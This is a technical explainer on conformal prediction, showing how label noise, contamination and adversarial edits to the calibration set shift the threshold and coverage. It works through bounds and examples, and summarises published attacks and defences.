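# Corrupted calibration data in conformal prediction

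## How conformal prediction uses calibration data

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns a model's output into a set of answers with a known chance of containing the right one. For a photograph, the set might hold two or three candidate labels; for tomorrow's temperature, it is a range. The user chooses a tolerated miss rate, alpha, and the set then contains the true answer with probability at least 1 − alpha. Statisticians call this probability the coverage, so an alpha of 0.1 gives a target coverage of 90%. Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and their collaborators developed the method from the late 1990s onwards. It is appealing largely because the guarantee holds for any model and any sample size, and does not require the data to follow a bell curve or any other particular distribution.

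Conformal prediction depends on a batch of labelled examples, the calibration set, which it uses only to determine how large the prediction sets have to be. Anyone who alters those examples changes every prediction set the method produces afterwards, and careless labelling can do the same.

### From a model to a prediction set

The most widely used version is split conformal prediction, which Harris Papadopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2002. In *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) explain it with an image classifier, a model that assigns a probability to each possible label. They reserve a calibration set of n labelled images (about 500) that were not used in training.

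Conformal prediction also needs a nonconformity score, a number that measures how badly a label fits an input according to the model. For a classifier, a simple choice is 1 minus the predicted probability of the label. If the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.7 and "fox" a probability of 0.05, then "cat" scores 0.3 and "fox" scores 0.95. For a model that predicts a quantity, the usual choice is the absolute residual, the distance between the prediction and the actual value. A forecast of 21 degrees on a day that reached 24 has a score of 3.

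With a score in hand, the user computes the score of every calibration example, using the label on record for it, and sorts the n results from smallest to largest. The threshold is the r-th smallest, where

r = (1 − alpha)(n + 1), rounded up.

For a new input, the user tries each possible label and keeps those that score at or below the threshold. If the score is one minus the classifier's probability and the threshold is 0.8, the prediction set for a photograph contains every label the classifier gives a probability of at least 0.2. If the score is the absolute residual and the threshold is 4 degrees, a temperature forecast of 21 degrees becomes the interval from 17 to 25 degrees.

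If the calibration set is very small, r can equal n + 1, and no calibration score has that rank. The convention is then to set the threshold to infinity, so the prediction set contains every possible label. At alpha = 0.1, this happens with fewer than nine calibration points.

Suppose, here and in what follows, that the calibration set has 99 examples and alpha = 0.1. Then r = 0.9 × 100 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score and nine calibration scores lie above it. Equivalently, a label enters the set exactly when 10 or more of the 99 calibration scores are at least as high as its own. This version of the rule makes it easier to see what tampering could do, because it shows that each calibration example counts equally in deciding whether a candidate label is unusually bad.

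*Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) and *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning* (Scholten and Günnemann, 2024) use scores that are high when a label fits well, the reverse of the scale used here. Their prediction sets keep the labels that score at or above a threshold near the bottom of the ranking. Flipping the sign of every score converts one form into the other, so the 10th smallest of 99 scores on their scale is the 90th smallest on ours.

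### Why the coverage is 90%

The proof assumes only that the data points are exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution stays the same when the points are reordered. Independent draws from a single distribution are exchangeable. Draws without replacement from a fixed pool are also exchangeable, although they are not independent. For example, if a hospital shuffles its patient records and takes the first 99 for calibration and the next one for testing, those 100 records are exchangeable.

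We apply the same score function to the 99 calibration points and one test point, using the test point's true label even though the user of the method doesn't know it. Because the points are exchangeable and the function is the same for each, the 100 scores are exchangeable too. We assume for now that no two scores are equal.

When the 99 calibration scores and the test score are ranked together from smallest to largest, exchangeability makes the test score equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The prediction set contains the true label exactly when the test score is at or below the 90th smallest calibration score, which means its rank is between 1 and 90. The coverage is therefore 90/100.

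The same argument for any n and r gives a coverage of r/(n + 1). Since r is (1 − alpha)(n + 1) rounded up, the coverage is at least 1 − alpha and exceeds it by less than 1/(n + 1). The formula for r uses n + 1 because the test score is ranked together with the n calibration scores. With 100 calibration points and a 90% target, r is 91, which gives a coverage of 91/101, or 90.1%. Using the 90th smallest score would give only 90/101, or 89.1%, even though 90% of the calibration scores are at or below it.

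Ties between scores can raise coverage but not lower it, so the guarantee still holds. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) prove in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* that ties raise coverage by at most the probability that the test score equals one of the calibration scores.

### The average and the single draw

The 90% in this argument is an average over random draws of both the test point and the calibration set. In practice, a hospital or company draws one calibration set, computes one threshold and uses it for months. The coverage over those months depends on which 99 examples it drew.

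If the data points are independent draws from one distribution and the scores vary continuously, this realised coverage has an exact distribution. Let F(t) be the probability that a new score is at most t. The coverage is then F evaluated at the threshold. Because the scores are continuous, F of a random score is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The realised coverage is therefore the 90th smallest of 99 independent uniform random numbers, which follows the bell-like Beta(90, 10) distribution. When the threshold is the rth smallest of n calibration scores, the distribution is Beta(r, n + 1 − r). Vovk connects the result to the theory of tolerance regions, which Samuel Wilks and John Tukey worked out in the 1940s.

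The mean of Beta(90, 10) is 0.9, which agrees with the rank argument. Its variance is alpha(1 − alpha)/(n + 2) = 0.09/101, so the standard deviation is about 3 percentage points. Roughly 46% of calibration sets of this size give coverage below 90%, and about 6% give coverage below 85%. With 30 calibration points and the same 90% target, the chance of coverage below 85% rises to about 15%, and the chance of coverage below 80% is about 4%, according to Ramos, Graziadei and Cabezas (2026) in *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws*. The spread shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest around 1,000 calibration points as a rule of thumb, because coverage then typically lies between 88% and 92%.

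A user who wants protection against an unlucky draw can choose a larger calibration score as the threshold. With 99 calibration points, using the 95th smallest score instead of the 90th gives the realised coverage a Beta(95, 5) distribution, so it is at least 90% for about 97 calibration sets in 100. The prediction sets are larger, and their average coverage is 95% where the user asked for 90%. This protection requires independent draws. Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that exchangeability is enough to guarantee average coverage but does not ensure that the scores in one calibration set resemble future scores.

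These 3 points of random variation are a useful baseline for judging damage from corruption. If an attack on a set of 99 examples lowers coverage by 2 points, its effect is hard to tell from that of an unlucky but uncorrupted sample.

The guarantee averages over inputs as well. Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of two groups of people, one making up 90% of the population and the other 10%. Prediction sets that always contain the right answer for the first group and never for the second have 90% coverage overall.

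### What the proof takes for granted

The rank argument requires, among other things, that the score function was chosen without using the calibration data. Reusing the training examples for calibration violates this requirement. Models usually fit their training examples better than new ones, so the calibration scores and the threshold come out too low, and the prediction sets miss the true outcome too often. A subtler mistake is to compare two models on the calibration set, pick the one with the smaller error, and calibrate it on the same examples.

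The argument also relies on the calibration points and the test point being exchangeable, given the training data. This assumption can fail even without an attacker. In *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022) ran the standard method on records of electricity use in Australia, where patterns drift over time, and found long stretches in which coverage dropped far below the 90% target. They also showed that, with n calibration points, the loss of coverage is at most the sum of n distances divided by n + 1. Each distance measures how much the joint distribution of the scores changes when one calibration point is swapped with the test point. It is the total variation distance, which is the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to any event. For exchangeable data, every distance is zero.

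Neither condition requires the model to be good. In the proof, the model is only part of a fixed function that turns data points into numbers, and the ranks of exchangeable numbers are uniform whatever the function. A bad model does make the prediction sets less useful. If a ten-label classifier's scores are pure noise, each label, right or wrong, has a 90% chance of scoring at or below the threshold, so the sets contain nine of the ten labels on average. They cover the truth 90% of the time but are nearly worthless. A user will at least notice the problem, because the sets are so large.

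The same reasoning applies to a model whose training data someone has deliberately corrupted, as long as the calibration and test points are still exchangeable given that data. *Split Conformal Interval Length Under Huber Contamination* (Zhang, Zhang and He, 2026) distinguishes the effects of training and calibration contamination for regression. Contaminated training data disturbs the fitted predictor, whereas contaminated calibration data shifts the threshold directly. Training on bad data therefore makes the prediction sets larger, but calibrating on clean data afterwards restores coverage.

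Conformal prediction has no later step that corrects a bad calibration set. Suppose someone changes a few of the 99 calibration examples but the test points stay clean. The test score still comes from the original distribution, but some of the calibration scores do not, so the test score is no longer equally likely to fall into each of the 100 gaps. If the altered examples have unusually low scores, the 90th smallest score, which is the threshold, moves down and the prediction sets lose some true labels. Unusually high scores move the threshold up and make the sets larger. How far it moves depends on how many examples change and on how the clean scores are spread.

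Scholten and Günnemann stress that exchangeability can hold for the population the data come from even when the labelled examples on disk are poisoned, for instance by someone who tampers with them during labelling. A statistical argument about the population therefore doesn't show that the file is clean. Checking coverage on the calibration set doesn't show this either, because the threshold is chosen so that 90 of the 99 recorded labels score at or below it, whether or not the set is poisoned. To detect the damage, a user needs clean labelled examples from another source.

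## Kinds of corruption: altered points, mixed-in data and noisy labels

The guarantees a user can still get from a corrupted calibration set depend on how it was corrupted. A hospital where clerks sometimes record the wrong label has a different problem from one where an insider edits five chosen records, even if both end up with five wrong labels. Researchers therefore start from a corruption model, which specifies which calibration points can change, in what way, and how much the changes may depend on the data and the predictor.

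### Where the errors come from

Crowd labelling is the most familiar source of wrong labels. Romano (2023), in the talk *Conformal Prediction is Robust to Label Noise*, cited an analysis of ten widely used datasets that found 3.4% wrong labels on average, and 6% in ImageNet, a collection of millions of photographs. Individual annotators can have higher error rates than that average. An earlier paper with the same title (Einbinder, Bates and colleagues, 2022) compared one person's labels for 10,000 small photographs with the majority vote of about 50 people, and the two differed on roughly 5% of the images.

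Language models now do some of the labelling and influence the people who do the rest. *Knowing Before Saying* (2025) used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to judge whether another model had answered mathematics questions correctly. On a test set of 1,000 answers, human checkers agreed with its verdicts 91% to 95% of the time, depending on the source of the questions. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) describes an experiment in which 410 annotators made more than 7,000 annotations on subjective tasks, some after seeing a label suggested by a language model. The annotators adopted the suggestions often enough to shift the overall mix of labels towards the model's. Nobody measured the effect on conformal prediction, but if the model being calibrated resembles the one that made the suggestions, the recorded labels would probably fit its predictions too well, making the calibration scores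 too low.

Some systems have no labelled calibration set and adjust their threshold using reports of whether each past prediction set contained the right answer. These reports may be wrong because of annotation mistakes, transmission errors, unreliable automatic evaluation or deliberate manipulation (Wang, Zecchin and Simeone, 2026, *Online Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Feedback*). In federated conformal prediction, several institutions calibrate together without sharing their data. For example, each hospital computes scores on its own patients and sends a summary to a central server. A dishonest hospital can send false scores without altering any patient record. Lari, Arablouei and Werner (2026) try to filter out this attack in *Communication-Efficient Byzantine-Robust Federated Conformal Prediction via Partial Sharing*.

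Corrupted examples can also enter through scraped data. In *Data Poisoning Attacks against Conformal Prediction*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) consider an attacker who spreads doctored examples that developers then collect along with a lot of ordinary data. Their attack targets the training data, but if the developers take their calibration set from the same collection, some of the doctored examples will end up there too.

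### Four corruption models

In the most permissive model, an adversary sees the whole calibration set and then arbitrarily replaces, adds or deletes up to k points, where k is the poisoning budget. Scholten and Günnemann measure the budget by the distance between the clean and poisoned datasets. Each insertion, deletion or flipped label adds one to this distance. A changed input adds two, however large the change, because they treat it as a deletion plus an insertion. A budget of 10 therefore allows ten flipped labels but only five changed inputs. The budget k used here counts a changed input once, so their numbers need converting.

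*Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2024) considers a weaker adversary, who can alter the inputs of at most k calibration points. Each altered input must stay within a small ball around the original. For an image, the ball contains every image within a fixed Euclidean distance (the square root of the summed squared pixel differences). For yes/no features, the ball limits how many can switch on and how many can switch off. In a second version, the attacker leaves the inputs unchanged and flips up to k labels. The calibration set stays the same size in both versions.

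These limits restrict how an attacker can change the scores. A ten-label classifier gives each photograph only ten possible scores. If the recorded label is already the one the model ranks highest, flipping it can only raise the score, so an attacker who wants lower scores has to find photographs where the model ranks another label higher. A method that tolerates k arbitrarily replaced points also tolerates these attacks, since they are a special case, but its prediction sets will be larger than they need to be against this weaker attacker.

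In the third model, Huber contamination, the calibration set is a random sample from a polluted source. The statistician Peter Huber introduced it in 1964, and Clarkson, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Split Conformal Prediction under Data Contamination*, apply it to calibration data. Each calibration point is an independent draw from the mixture

(1 − ε)P + εQ,

where P is the clean distribution, Q is any other distribution over inputs and labels, and ε is the contamination rate.

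Random label noise changes the labels but not the inputs. Einbinder, Feldman and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise Robustness of Conformal Prediction*, write the recorded label as a function of the true label and a random number. Under uniform noise, the label is kept with probability 1 − ε and otherwise replaced by one drawn uniformly from all K labels. The draw sometimes returns the true label, so the actual error rate is ε(K − 1)/K, or 4.5% with ten labels and an ε of 5%. In other definitions, the replacement is drawn only from the K − 1 wrong labels, which makes ε the error rate itself, so noise levels from different papers are not always comparable.

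For K classes, a K × K transition matrix describes class-dependent noise. Its entry in row i and column j is the probability that true label i is recorded as j. Einbinder and colleagues' 2022 paper gives a medical example in which abnormal cases are rare and annotators tend to label them as normal.

| Model | Who picks the points | What the corruptor knows | Number of points hit |
|---|---|---|---|
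| Arbitrary changes | The adversary | The data, the model and the score | At most k |
| Limited changes | The adversary | The data, the model and the score | At most k |
| Huber contamination | Chance | Possibly the model and P, but not which points will come from Q | Random, εn on average |
| Random label noise | Chance, at a rate that may depend on the true class | At most the true label | Random, n times the error rate on average |

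When the number of contaminated points is random, it often exceeds a fixed cap set near its average. With 99 calibration points and an ε of 5%, the average is about five, but more than a third of calibration sets contain six or more contaminated points, and about 3% contain at least ten. A guarantee for k = 5 would not apply to any of these sets. Zhang and colleagues also analyse an intermediate case in which the corruptor replaces a fixed number of points, chosen at random. Their bound on interval length for this case has the same contamination terms and omits only the part that comes from the random count.

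Under Huber contamination, the uncontaminated points are still a random sample from P, but an adversary who chooses which points to corrupt can bias the rest. For example, the adversary could delete the examples with the highest scores, so that every remaining record is genuine but the collection as a whole is misleading. An attacker who plants material on the web has less control. If 50 of 990 collected examples are doctored and the developers set aside 99 at random for calibration, about five doctored examples will be among them, and the attacker can't choose which ones. Huber contamination describes this case fairly well, although the attacker designed every doctored example.

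Uniform label noise is a special case of Huber contamination in which Q pairs genuine inputs with random labels. Class-dependent noise can require an ε as high as the error rate of the worst-affected class. Suppose a disease affects 5% of patients and a clinic records every patient as healthy. Only 5% of the labels are wrong, but ε must be 1, because any smaller value would imply that some sick patients are labeled correctly.

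### Two annotators with the same error rate

Suppose an annotator labels the 99 calibration photographs, each with one of ten labels, and gets about 5% of them wrong. If the errors come from occasionally clicking on a random label, they are uniform noise. A reasonably accurate model classifies most of the mislabelled photographs correctly. A random wrong label on such a photograph usually has a high score, so the errors tend to raise the threshold.

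Now suppose that somebody gives the annotator the model's predictions and a bribe to make the prediction sets too small. The annotator still mislabels only five photographs, but chooses ones on which the model is confidently wrong and records the model's answer as the true label. A photograph that scored 0.95 with its true label might now score 0.1, so the changes can lower the threshold but cannot raise it. This is a limited-change attack with k = 5. A correction designed for uniform noise could make the problem worse, since it would typically lower the threshold further.

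A supervisor who rechecks 100 randomly chosen labels might find five errors in both cases and estimate an error rate of 5%. To tell the cases apart, the supervisor would have to look at which labels are wrong and how they relate to the model's predictions, and five errors provide little evidence about that.

Even when label errors are entirely random, their rate alone does not determine how they affect coverage. Einbinder and colleagues (2022) simulated a ten-class problem with a 90% coverage target and mislabelled 5% of the training and calibration data. They measured clean coverage, the probability that a prediction set contains the true label of an uncorrupted test point. Uniform label flips raised clean coverage to about 94% for an ideal classifier, but it fell when the errors turned the rarest classes into the most common one.

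The annotators who accepted a language model's suggestions fall between these two cases. Their errors aren't deliberate, but they depend on a model's predictions. If that model is the one being calibrated, or a similar one, the errors don't count as random label noise. A cautious user would treat them as adversarial and try to bound their number. The bound has to allow for chance variation. For 99 photographs and a 5% error rate, k = 9 is large enough for about 97% of calibration sets, if the errors occur independently.

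### What an attacker may want

An attacker who wants to lower coverage must lower the threshold. This also makes the prediction sets smaller, which users may prefer because they look more precise. Lari and colleagues simulate this attack with participants who report scores close to zero. In the opposite attack, participants report the highest possible scores, which makes the intervals too wide to be useful. Coverage goes up, so a check for missed answers will not catch the attack. Lari and colleagues call the first an efficiency attack and the second a coverage attack, the reverse of what many readers would expect from the effects.

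An attacker may also target one particular input, such as one patient's scan, and can change its prediction set while average coverage stays at 90%. Scholten and Günnemann define reliability for each input separately. A prediction set is coverage reliable if no attack within the budget can remove a label from it, and size reliable if no such attack can add one.

Corrupting calibration data is a poor way to target a single input, because in split conformal prediction every input shares one threshold. Lowering it far enough to remove a label from one patient's set also removes labels with scores in the same range from other patients' sets. To single out an input, the attacker has to change the scores, which come from the trained model.

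Li and colleagues do this by poisoning the training data. Their main attack is black-box, meaning the attacker can't see the model's parameters, its training procedure or its developers' data, and can't alter the test inputs. The attacker can add a limited number of manipulated examples to the training data, and has a similar dataset to train a substitute model on.

The attacker then looks for small changes to some of the training images, meant to make a model trained on the altered images give the chosen target inputs smaller or larger prediction sets. Two further terms in the objective push the model to keep predicting the correct label for the targets and to keep that label in their sets, which makes the tampering harder to notice.

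This search is difficult because each candidate change requires training a new model, and because set size changes in whole numbers and so gives no gradient to follow. Li and colleagues replace set size with a smooth quantity based on the gaps between the target's label scores and the calibration scores. They estimate the effect of swapping training images without retraining, using the influence function, a formula from robust statistics. To make the doctored images work on a model the attacker has never seen, they optimise against the least favourable parameters close to those of the substitute model.

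They tested the attack on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with clean calibration data and a coverage target of 90%. The doctored images made up 2% of the training data, and no pixel changed by more than 16 of 255 brightness levels. With one minus the classifier's probability as the score, the targets' prediction sets shrank by 48%, close to the 50% that would have cut them from an average of 2.0 labels to one. With RAPS, a score that adds a penalty to discourage large sets, they shrank by 54%, out of a possible 64% or so. Random noise added to the same share of images shrank the sets by less than 32%.

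Overall coverage stayed close to that of the unpoisoned model, as expected from the rank argument for poisoned training data. The poisoning harms users by removing a warning. For example, a doctor who would have seen two possible diagnoses now sees one and has less reason to order another test.

Li and colleagues describe existing defences against data poisoning as ineffective, which is a little stronger than their results support. The defences noticeably weakened the attack, though it still worked in every case. With the simple probability score, the attack shrank prediction sets by 46% without a defence and by 34% to 39% with any of three defences. With a score designed to resist adversarial test inputs, two of those defences roughly halved the reduction, from 49% to about 25%. The experiments used image benchmarks and assumed an attacker with data much like the developers' own.

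### Coverage of the wrong test points

Under Huber contamination, the formal guarantee of conformal prediction never actually breaks. The calibration points are independent draws from the mixture, so the rank argument still gives 90% coverage, but, as Clarkson and colleagues point out, only for a test point that also comes from the mixture. Most users want to know about clean test points. The two kinds of coverage are related by

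mixture coverage = (1 − ε) × clean coverage + ε × coverage of points from Q.

The 90% guarantee applies only to coverage on the mixture. If the points from Q have very low scores, the prediction sets nearly always contain their recorded labels, so clean coverage can fall below 90% while mixture coverage stays at 90%. If the points from Q have very high scores, the sets nearly always miss their labels, and clean coverage has to be above 90% to compensate. With ε at 5% and mixture coverage of exactly 90%, clean coverage could be anywhere from 89.5% to 94.7%.

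Random label noise has the same effect. Einbinder and colleagues (2024) note that sets calibrated on noisy labels contain the noisy label at the target rate. In a hospital with a 90% target, 90% of prediction sets contain the label annotators would have given the next patient, which may not be what the patient has. They proved in 2022 that coverage of the true label cannot be guaranteed in general without further assumptions. For any noise that changes the labels, there is a score function for which calibrating on noisy labels covers the true label less often than calibrating on clean labels.

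Testing on a second batch from the same annotators will not reveal the problem, because that batch also comes from the mixture and the measured coverage will be close to 90%.

An adversary who edits the calibration set after seeing it removes even this nominal guarantee. The edits depend on the particular points in the set, so the edited set no longer consists of independent draws from any distribution, and the rank argument no longer guarantees 90% coverage for any population of test points.

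## How far a few altered points can move the threshold

An adversary who edits the calibration set invalidates the 90% guarantee, but a weaker guarantee still holds if the number of edits is limited. The unedited points still come from the original distribution and limit how far the threshold can move, so counting them is enough to find the worst case.

### Replacing high scores with low ones

In the earlier example, there are 99 calibration scores and the threshold is the 90th smallest. An attacker who wants the prediction sets to miss more true labels alters five high-scoring examples so that their scores become the five lowest. The method still takes the 90th smallest of 99 scores, but because the altered points now fill the first five places, the new threshold is only the 85th smallest score in the clean list.

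The rank argument then gives the clean coverage. A clean test score is equally likely to fall into any of the 100 gaps around the 99 clean scores, and 85 of those gaps lie below the 85th smallest. Coverage drops from 90% to 85%. In general, k replacements lower it from r/(n + 1) to

(r − k)/(n + 1).

No other choice of k replacements lowers the threshold further. After any k replacements, at least r scores are at or below the new threshold. At most k of these belong to altered points, so at least r − k belong to untouched ones. The new threshold therefore cannot be lower than the (r − k)-th smallest clean score. This bound holds for every model and score function, even if the attacker knows both fully.

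The attacker can choose any five of the 14 examples ranked 86th or higher and change their scores to any values at or below the 85th smallest clean score.

Each replaced point lowers coverage by 1/(n + 1), which is one percentage point with 99 calibration points and a tenth of a point with 999. The loss does not depend on alpha, so it matters more when the target is strict. With 999 calibration points and a 99% target, five replacements lower coverage to 98.5%, which raises the rate at which prediction sets miss the true value by half, from 1% to 1.5%.

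The formula gives the average loss in coverage, but the same loss can correspond to a small or large shift in the threshold, depending on how closely the clean scores are spaced around the 90th smallest. If they are crowded there, the threshold may move from 0.80 to 0.78, and few prediction sets will change. If they are sparse, it may move from 0.80 to 0.55, and a label then needs a predicted probability of 45% to enter the set instead of 20%.

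### Deleting and inserting

Replacing a calibration point means deleting one and inserting another, and these two steps do very different amounts of harm. Each step changes the number of calibration points, so the method recomputes the rank it uses.

If the attacker deletes the five highest scores, 94 remain, and the threshold is the score at rank 0.9 × 95 = 85.5, rounded up to 86. Only top scores were deleted, so this is also the 86th smallest clean score, and coverage is 86%. If the attacker instead inserts five very low scores, there are 104, and the rank is 0.9 × 105 = 94.5, rounded up to 95. Five of the scores below that rank are planted, so the threshold is the 90th smallest clean score and coverage remains at 90%.

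Ignoring rounding, deleting k high scores lowers coverage by (1 − alpha)k/(n + 1), and inserting k low scores lowers it by alpha × k/(n + 1). At a 90% target, a deletion is therefore nine times as damaging as an insertion. Only nine of the 99 scores lie above the threshold, so deleting five of them removes more than half of that group. Adding five low scores to the roughly ninety others hardly changes their share of the total.

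The other form of the rule, in which a label enters the set when enough calibration scores are at least as high as its own, gives the same result. On clean data, the label needs 10 such scores out of 99. After the five deletions, it needs 9 out of 94. The deleted scores would also have counted, so this is equivalent to needing 14 of the original 99. After the five insertions, the label needs 10 out of 104. The inserted scores are too low to count for any plausible label, so it still needs 10 of the original 99.

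Deletion is also hard to detect afterwards, because it leaves no false records. An auditor who checks all 94 remaining labels will find them correct. A well-meaning curator who discards the five worst-fitting examples as suspected labelling errors lowers the threshold exactly as an attacker would. If the discarded labels were correct, coverage falls to 86%.

How far an attacker can lower coverage with a given budget depends on how the budget counts each change. Scholten and Günnemann count a changed input as two units and a deleted point or flipped label as one. With 99 calibration points and a budget of ten units, an attacker can change five inputs and lower coverage to 85% at worst, or delete ten points and lower it to 81%. Flipping ten labels could lower it to 80%, if the attacker can find labels that produce low enough scores.

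### Pushing the threshold up

An attacker can also raise the threshold by replacing five low scores with very high ones. The 90th smallest score in the altered list is then the 95th smallest clean score, so clean coverage rises to 95% and the prediction sets grow.

With nine replacements, the threshold is the highest clean score and coverage is 99%. With ten, only 89 clean scores remain, so the attacker controls the 90th smallest score and can make it as high as the score function allows. If scores have no upper limit, the threshold can be infinite, and every prediction set then contains every possible answer. In general, raising the threshold this far takes n − r + 1 replacements, a share of the data close to alpha that statisticians call the breakdown point.

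Ten replacements that lower the threshold reduce coverage to 80%, which is bad but leaves the threshold meaningful. Reducing coverage to zero would take 90 replacements. An attacker who wants to make the method useless can therefore do so much more easily by forcing huge prediction sets.

For an upward attack, insertion does most of the harm, since high scores are now the scarce ones.

| Five points changed, n = 99 | Scores in the list | Rank used | Lowest clean coverage | Highest clean coverage |
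|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced | 99 | 90 | 85% | 95% |
| Deleted | 94 | 86 | 86% | 91% |
| Inserted | 104 | 95 | 90% | 95% |

Someone who can add records but not change existing ones, such as a contributor to an open dataset, can do little to lower coverage. Ten planted low scores lower it by one percentage point, but eleven planted high scores are enough to make the threshold arbitrarily high.

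### Which scores an attacker can reach

All of this assumes that the attacker can give a point any score. Whether that is realistic depends on what the attacker can edit.

When the task is to predict a quantity, editing the recorded values is enough to reach the worst case in both directions. Setting a recorded temperature equal to the model's forecast gives a residual of zero. Setting it to 5,000 degrees gives a very large residual, although a simple plausibility check would catch that value.

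Classification restricts the attacker more, because flipping a label can lower the score only where the model misclassifies the photograph. Changing the label there to the model's top choice gives the lowest possible score for that photograph. An accurate model therefore limits how far label flips can lower the threshold. If it classifies 95 of the 99 calibration photographs correctly, at most four flips can lower a score, and coverage cannot fall below 86% however many labels the attacker changes.

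Changing the label of a misclassified photograph may not lower the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.3 and the model gives the recorded label a probability of 0.40 and its top choice 0.45. Changing the label to that top choice lowers the score from 0.60 to 0.55, which is still above the threshold, so the threshold does not fall. To lower it, the attacker needs photographs on which the model is confidently wrong.

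Flips that raise scores are easier to find, because nearly every photograph has some label to which the model assigns almost no probability, and that label's score is close to 1. Ten such flips among 99 points put the threshold at the lowest of the ten new scores. This threshold is finite but may admit nearly every label.

An attacker who can change only the inputs, within a small ball around each original, has less freedom still. The attacker searches for a small change that makes the model more confident in the recorded label, and the size of the effect depends on how sensitive the model is. For the smoothed scores that Zargarbashi and colleagues use, there is an exact limit. Smoothing means adding random noise to the image many times and averaging the resulting scores, which must lie between 0 and 1. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, a change of Euclidean length d can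 lower the average score s to no less than

Φ(Φ⁻¹(s) − d/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal curve. With σ = 0.25 and d = 0.125, values close to those in their experiments, a score of 0.95 can fall to about 0.87 and a score of 0.50 to about 0.31. A label flip, by comparison, can take a score from 0.95 to 0.1 in one step.

Federated calibration lets a dishonest participant report any scores. Kang, Lin and colleagues (2024) simulated this in *Certifiably Byzantine-Robust Federated Conformal Prediction*, using five image and medical datasets and a 90% coverage target. Each client sent the server a histogram of its scores, and 40% of the clients were malicious. When those clients reported the best possible fit for every example, coverage of the standard method fell to between 80.5% and 83.7%. When they reported the worst possible fit, every prediction set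 contained every label, including all 200 classes of Tiny-ImageNet, so coverage was 100%.

The loss of coverage depends on which scores an attacker changes as well as on how many. Under the replacement formula, replacing the top 40% of the scores would leave a coverage of about 50%. A malicious client can overwrite only its own scores, which are a roughly representative sample, so the honest clients' high scores remain. If 40% of the reported scores are at the bottom, the threshold has to cover another 50% of the total from the honest 60%, so coverage is 50/60, or about 83%. This is consistent with the loss of 6 to 10 points in the simulation.

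Kang and colleagues also had the malicious clients add random noise to their scores without trying to raise or lower them. Coverage rose on all five datasets, to between 93.7% and 100%. Noise spreads the scores out, which lengthens the upper tail and raises a threshold set near the top of the sorted scores.

### An attack or an unlucky draw

The 85% in the first example is an average over calibration sets. For independent draws with continuous scores, realised coverage follows a Beta(90, 10) distribution without the attack and Beta(85, 15) with it. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that when scores can tie, the Beta distribution becomes a lower bound on coverage, so ties do not lower it. The standard deviation is about 3.0 points without the attack and 3.6 with it, and the two distributions overlap considerably. About 6% of clean calibration sets give coverage below 85%, compared with about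 47% of attacked ones. About 7% of attacked sets still give coverage of at least 90%, because they happened to give unusually high coverage before the attack.

The loss also varies. It is the share of the clean population whose scores lie between the 85th and 90th smallest calibration scores, and it follows a Beta(5, 95) distribution. Its mean is 5 points, but in 95% of draws it lies between about 1.7 and 10 points.

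Altered points have the largest effect on small calibration sets. In the 30-point example from Ramos and colleagues, replacing one point moves the threshold from the 28th smallest score to the 27th. This raises the chance of coverage below 85% from about 15% to about 32%, and the chance of coverage below 80% from 4% to 12%.

If a hospital checks its coverage on fresh, clean labels, the finite test set adds more randomness. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) explains that the measured coverage follows a Beta-Binomial distribution, which is wider than the Beta. With 99 calibration points and 100 test points, the standard deviation of the measured coverage is about 4.2 percentage points. With 1,000 test points it is about 3.1, and adding more cannot bring it below about 3.0 because the remaining variation comes from the calibration draw.

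A large enough test will show the hospital that its coverage is 85%, but not why. If attackers poison one calibration set in a hundred in this way, only about 7% of the sets with coverage below 85% are poisoned, and the rest have low coverage by chance. The cause makes no difference to the patients, and a hospital with hundreds of fresh, trustworthy labels can calibrate on those instead. But the cause does matter for deciding whether to investigate the people who handled the data.

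A repeated attack is easier to distinguish from chance. If the hospital draws a new calibration set every month and an attacker replaces five points each time, the average shortfall over a year is still 5 percentage points, but the standard deviation of that average shrinks to about 1 percentage point, so chance alone would hardly ever produce a shortfall that large.

A larger calibration set also helps, as long as the number of points an attacker can replace doesn't grow in proportion. With a 90% target, the standard deviation of coverage is about 0.3/√n. Replacing k points lowers coverage by about k/n, so the loss stays within one standard deviation when k is at most about 0.3√n. That allows 3 replaced points out of 99 (3%), 9 out of 999 (0.9%) and 30 out of 9,999 (0.3%).

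### Damage measured on images

Zargarbashi and colleagues measured how much coverage the standard method loses on CIFAR-10, with a 90% target and calibration sets of 100 to 150 images. They kept the sets this small because they consider 1,000 labelled calibration examples unrealistic in many applications. Their main score, adaptive prediction sets (APS), adds the probabilities of all labels the model ranks above the candidate, plus a random fraction of the candidate's own probability. The top-ranked label still has the lowest score at each input, so an attacker's best flips are the same as before.

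Average coverage was 89.7% without an attack, 87.2% with one adversarially flipped label, and 85.9% with two. Sets calibrated with the paper's own robust method kept coverage at 90%.

These drops exceed the bound from the counting argument. Replacing one score can lower coverage by at most 1/101, or 1.0 percentage point, with 100 calibration points, and by at most 0.7 percentage points with 150. The measured losses were 2.5 percentage points for one flip and 3.8 for two. A single flip could cause a 2.5-point loss only with 39 or fewer calibration points. Random variation is unlikely to explain the gap, since each figure is an average over 100 calibration draws and should be accurate to about 0.3 percentage points.

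Rounding may explain part of the gap. For attacks on inputs, an integer program (an optimisation over whole numbers) selects the points to alter, and it has its own rule for rounding the rank. If the label attack used the same program but the clean threshold came from an ordinary quantile function, the measured effect of the first flip would include a jump of an extra rank. The second flip lowered coverage by only 1.3 points more, much nearer to the theoretical limit, which fits this explanation. The experiment confirms that one or two chosen labels can noticeably lower coverage, but the formula is a better guide to how much each label lowers it.

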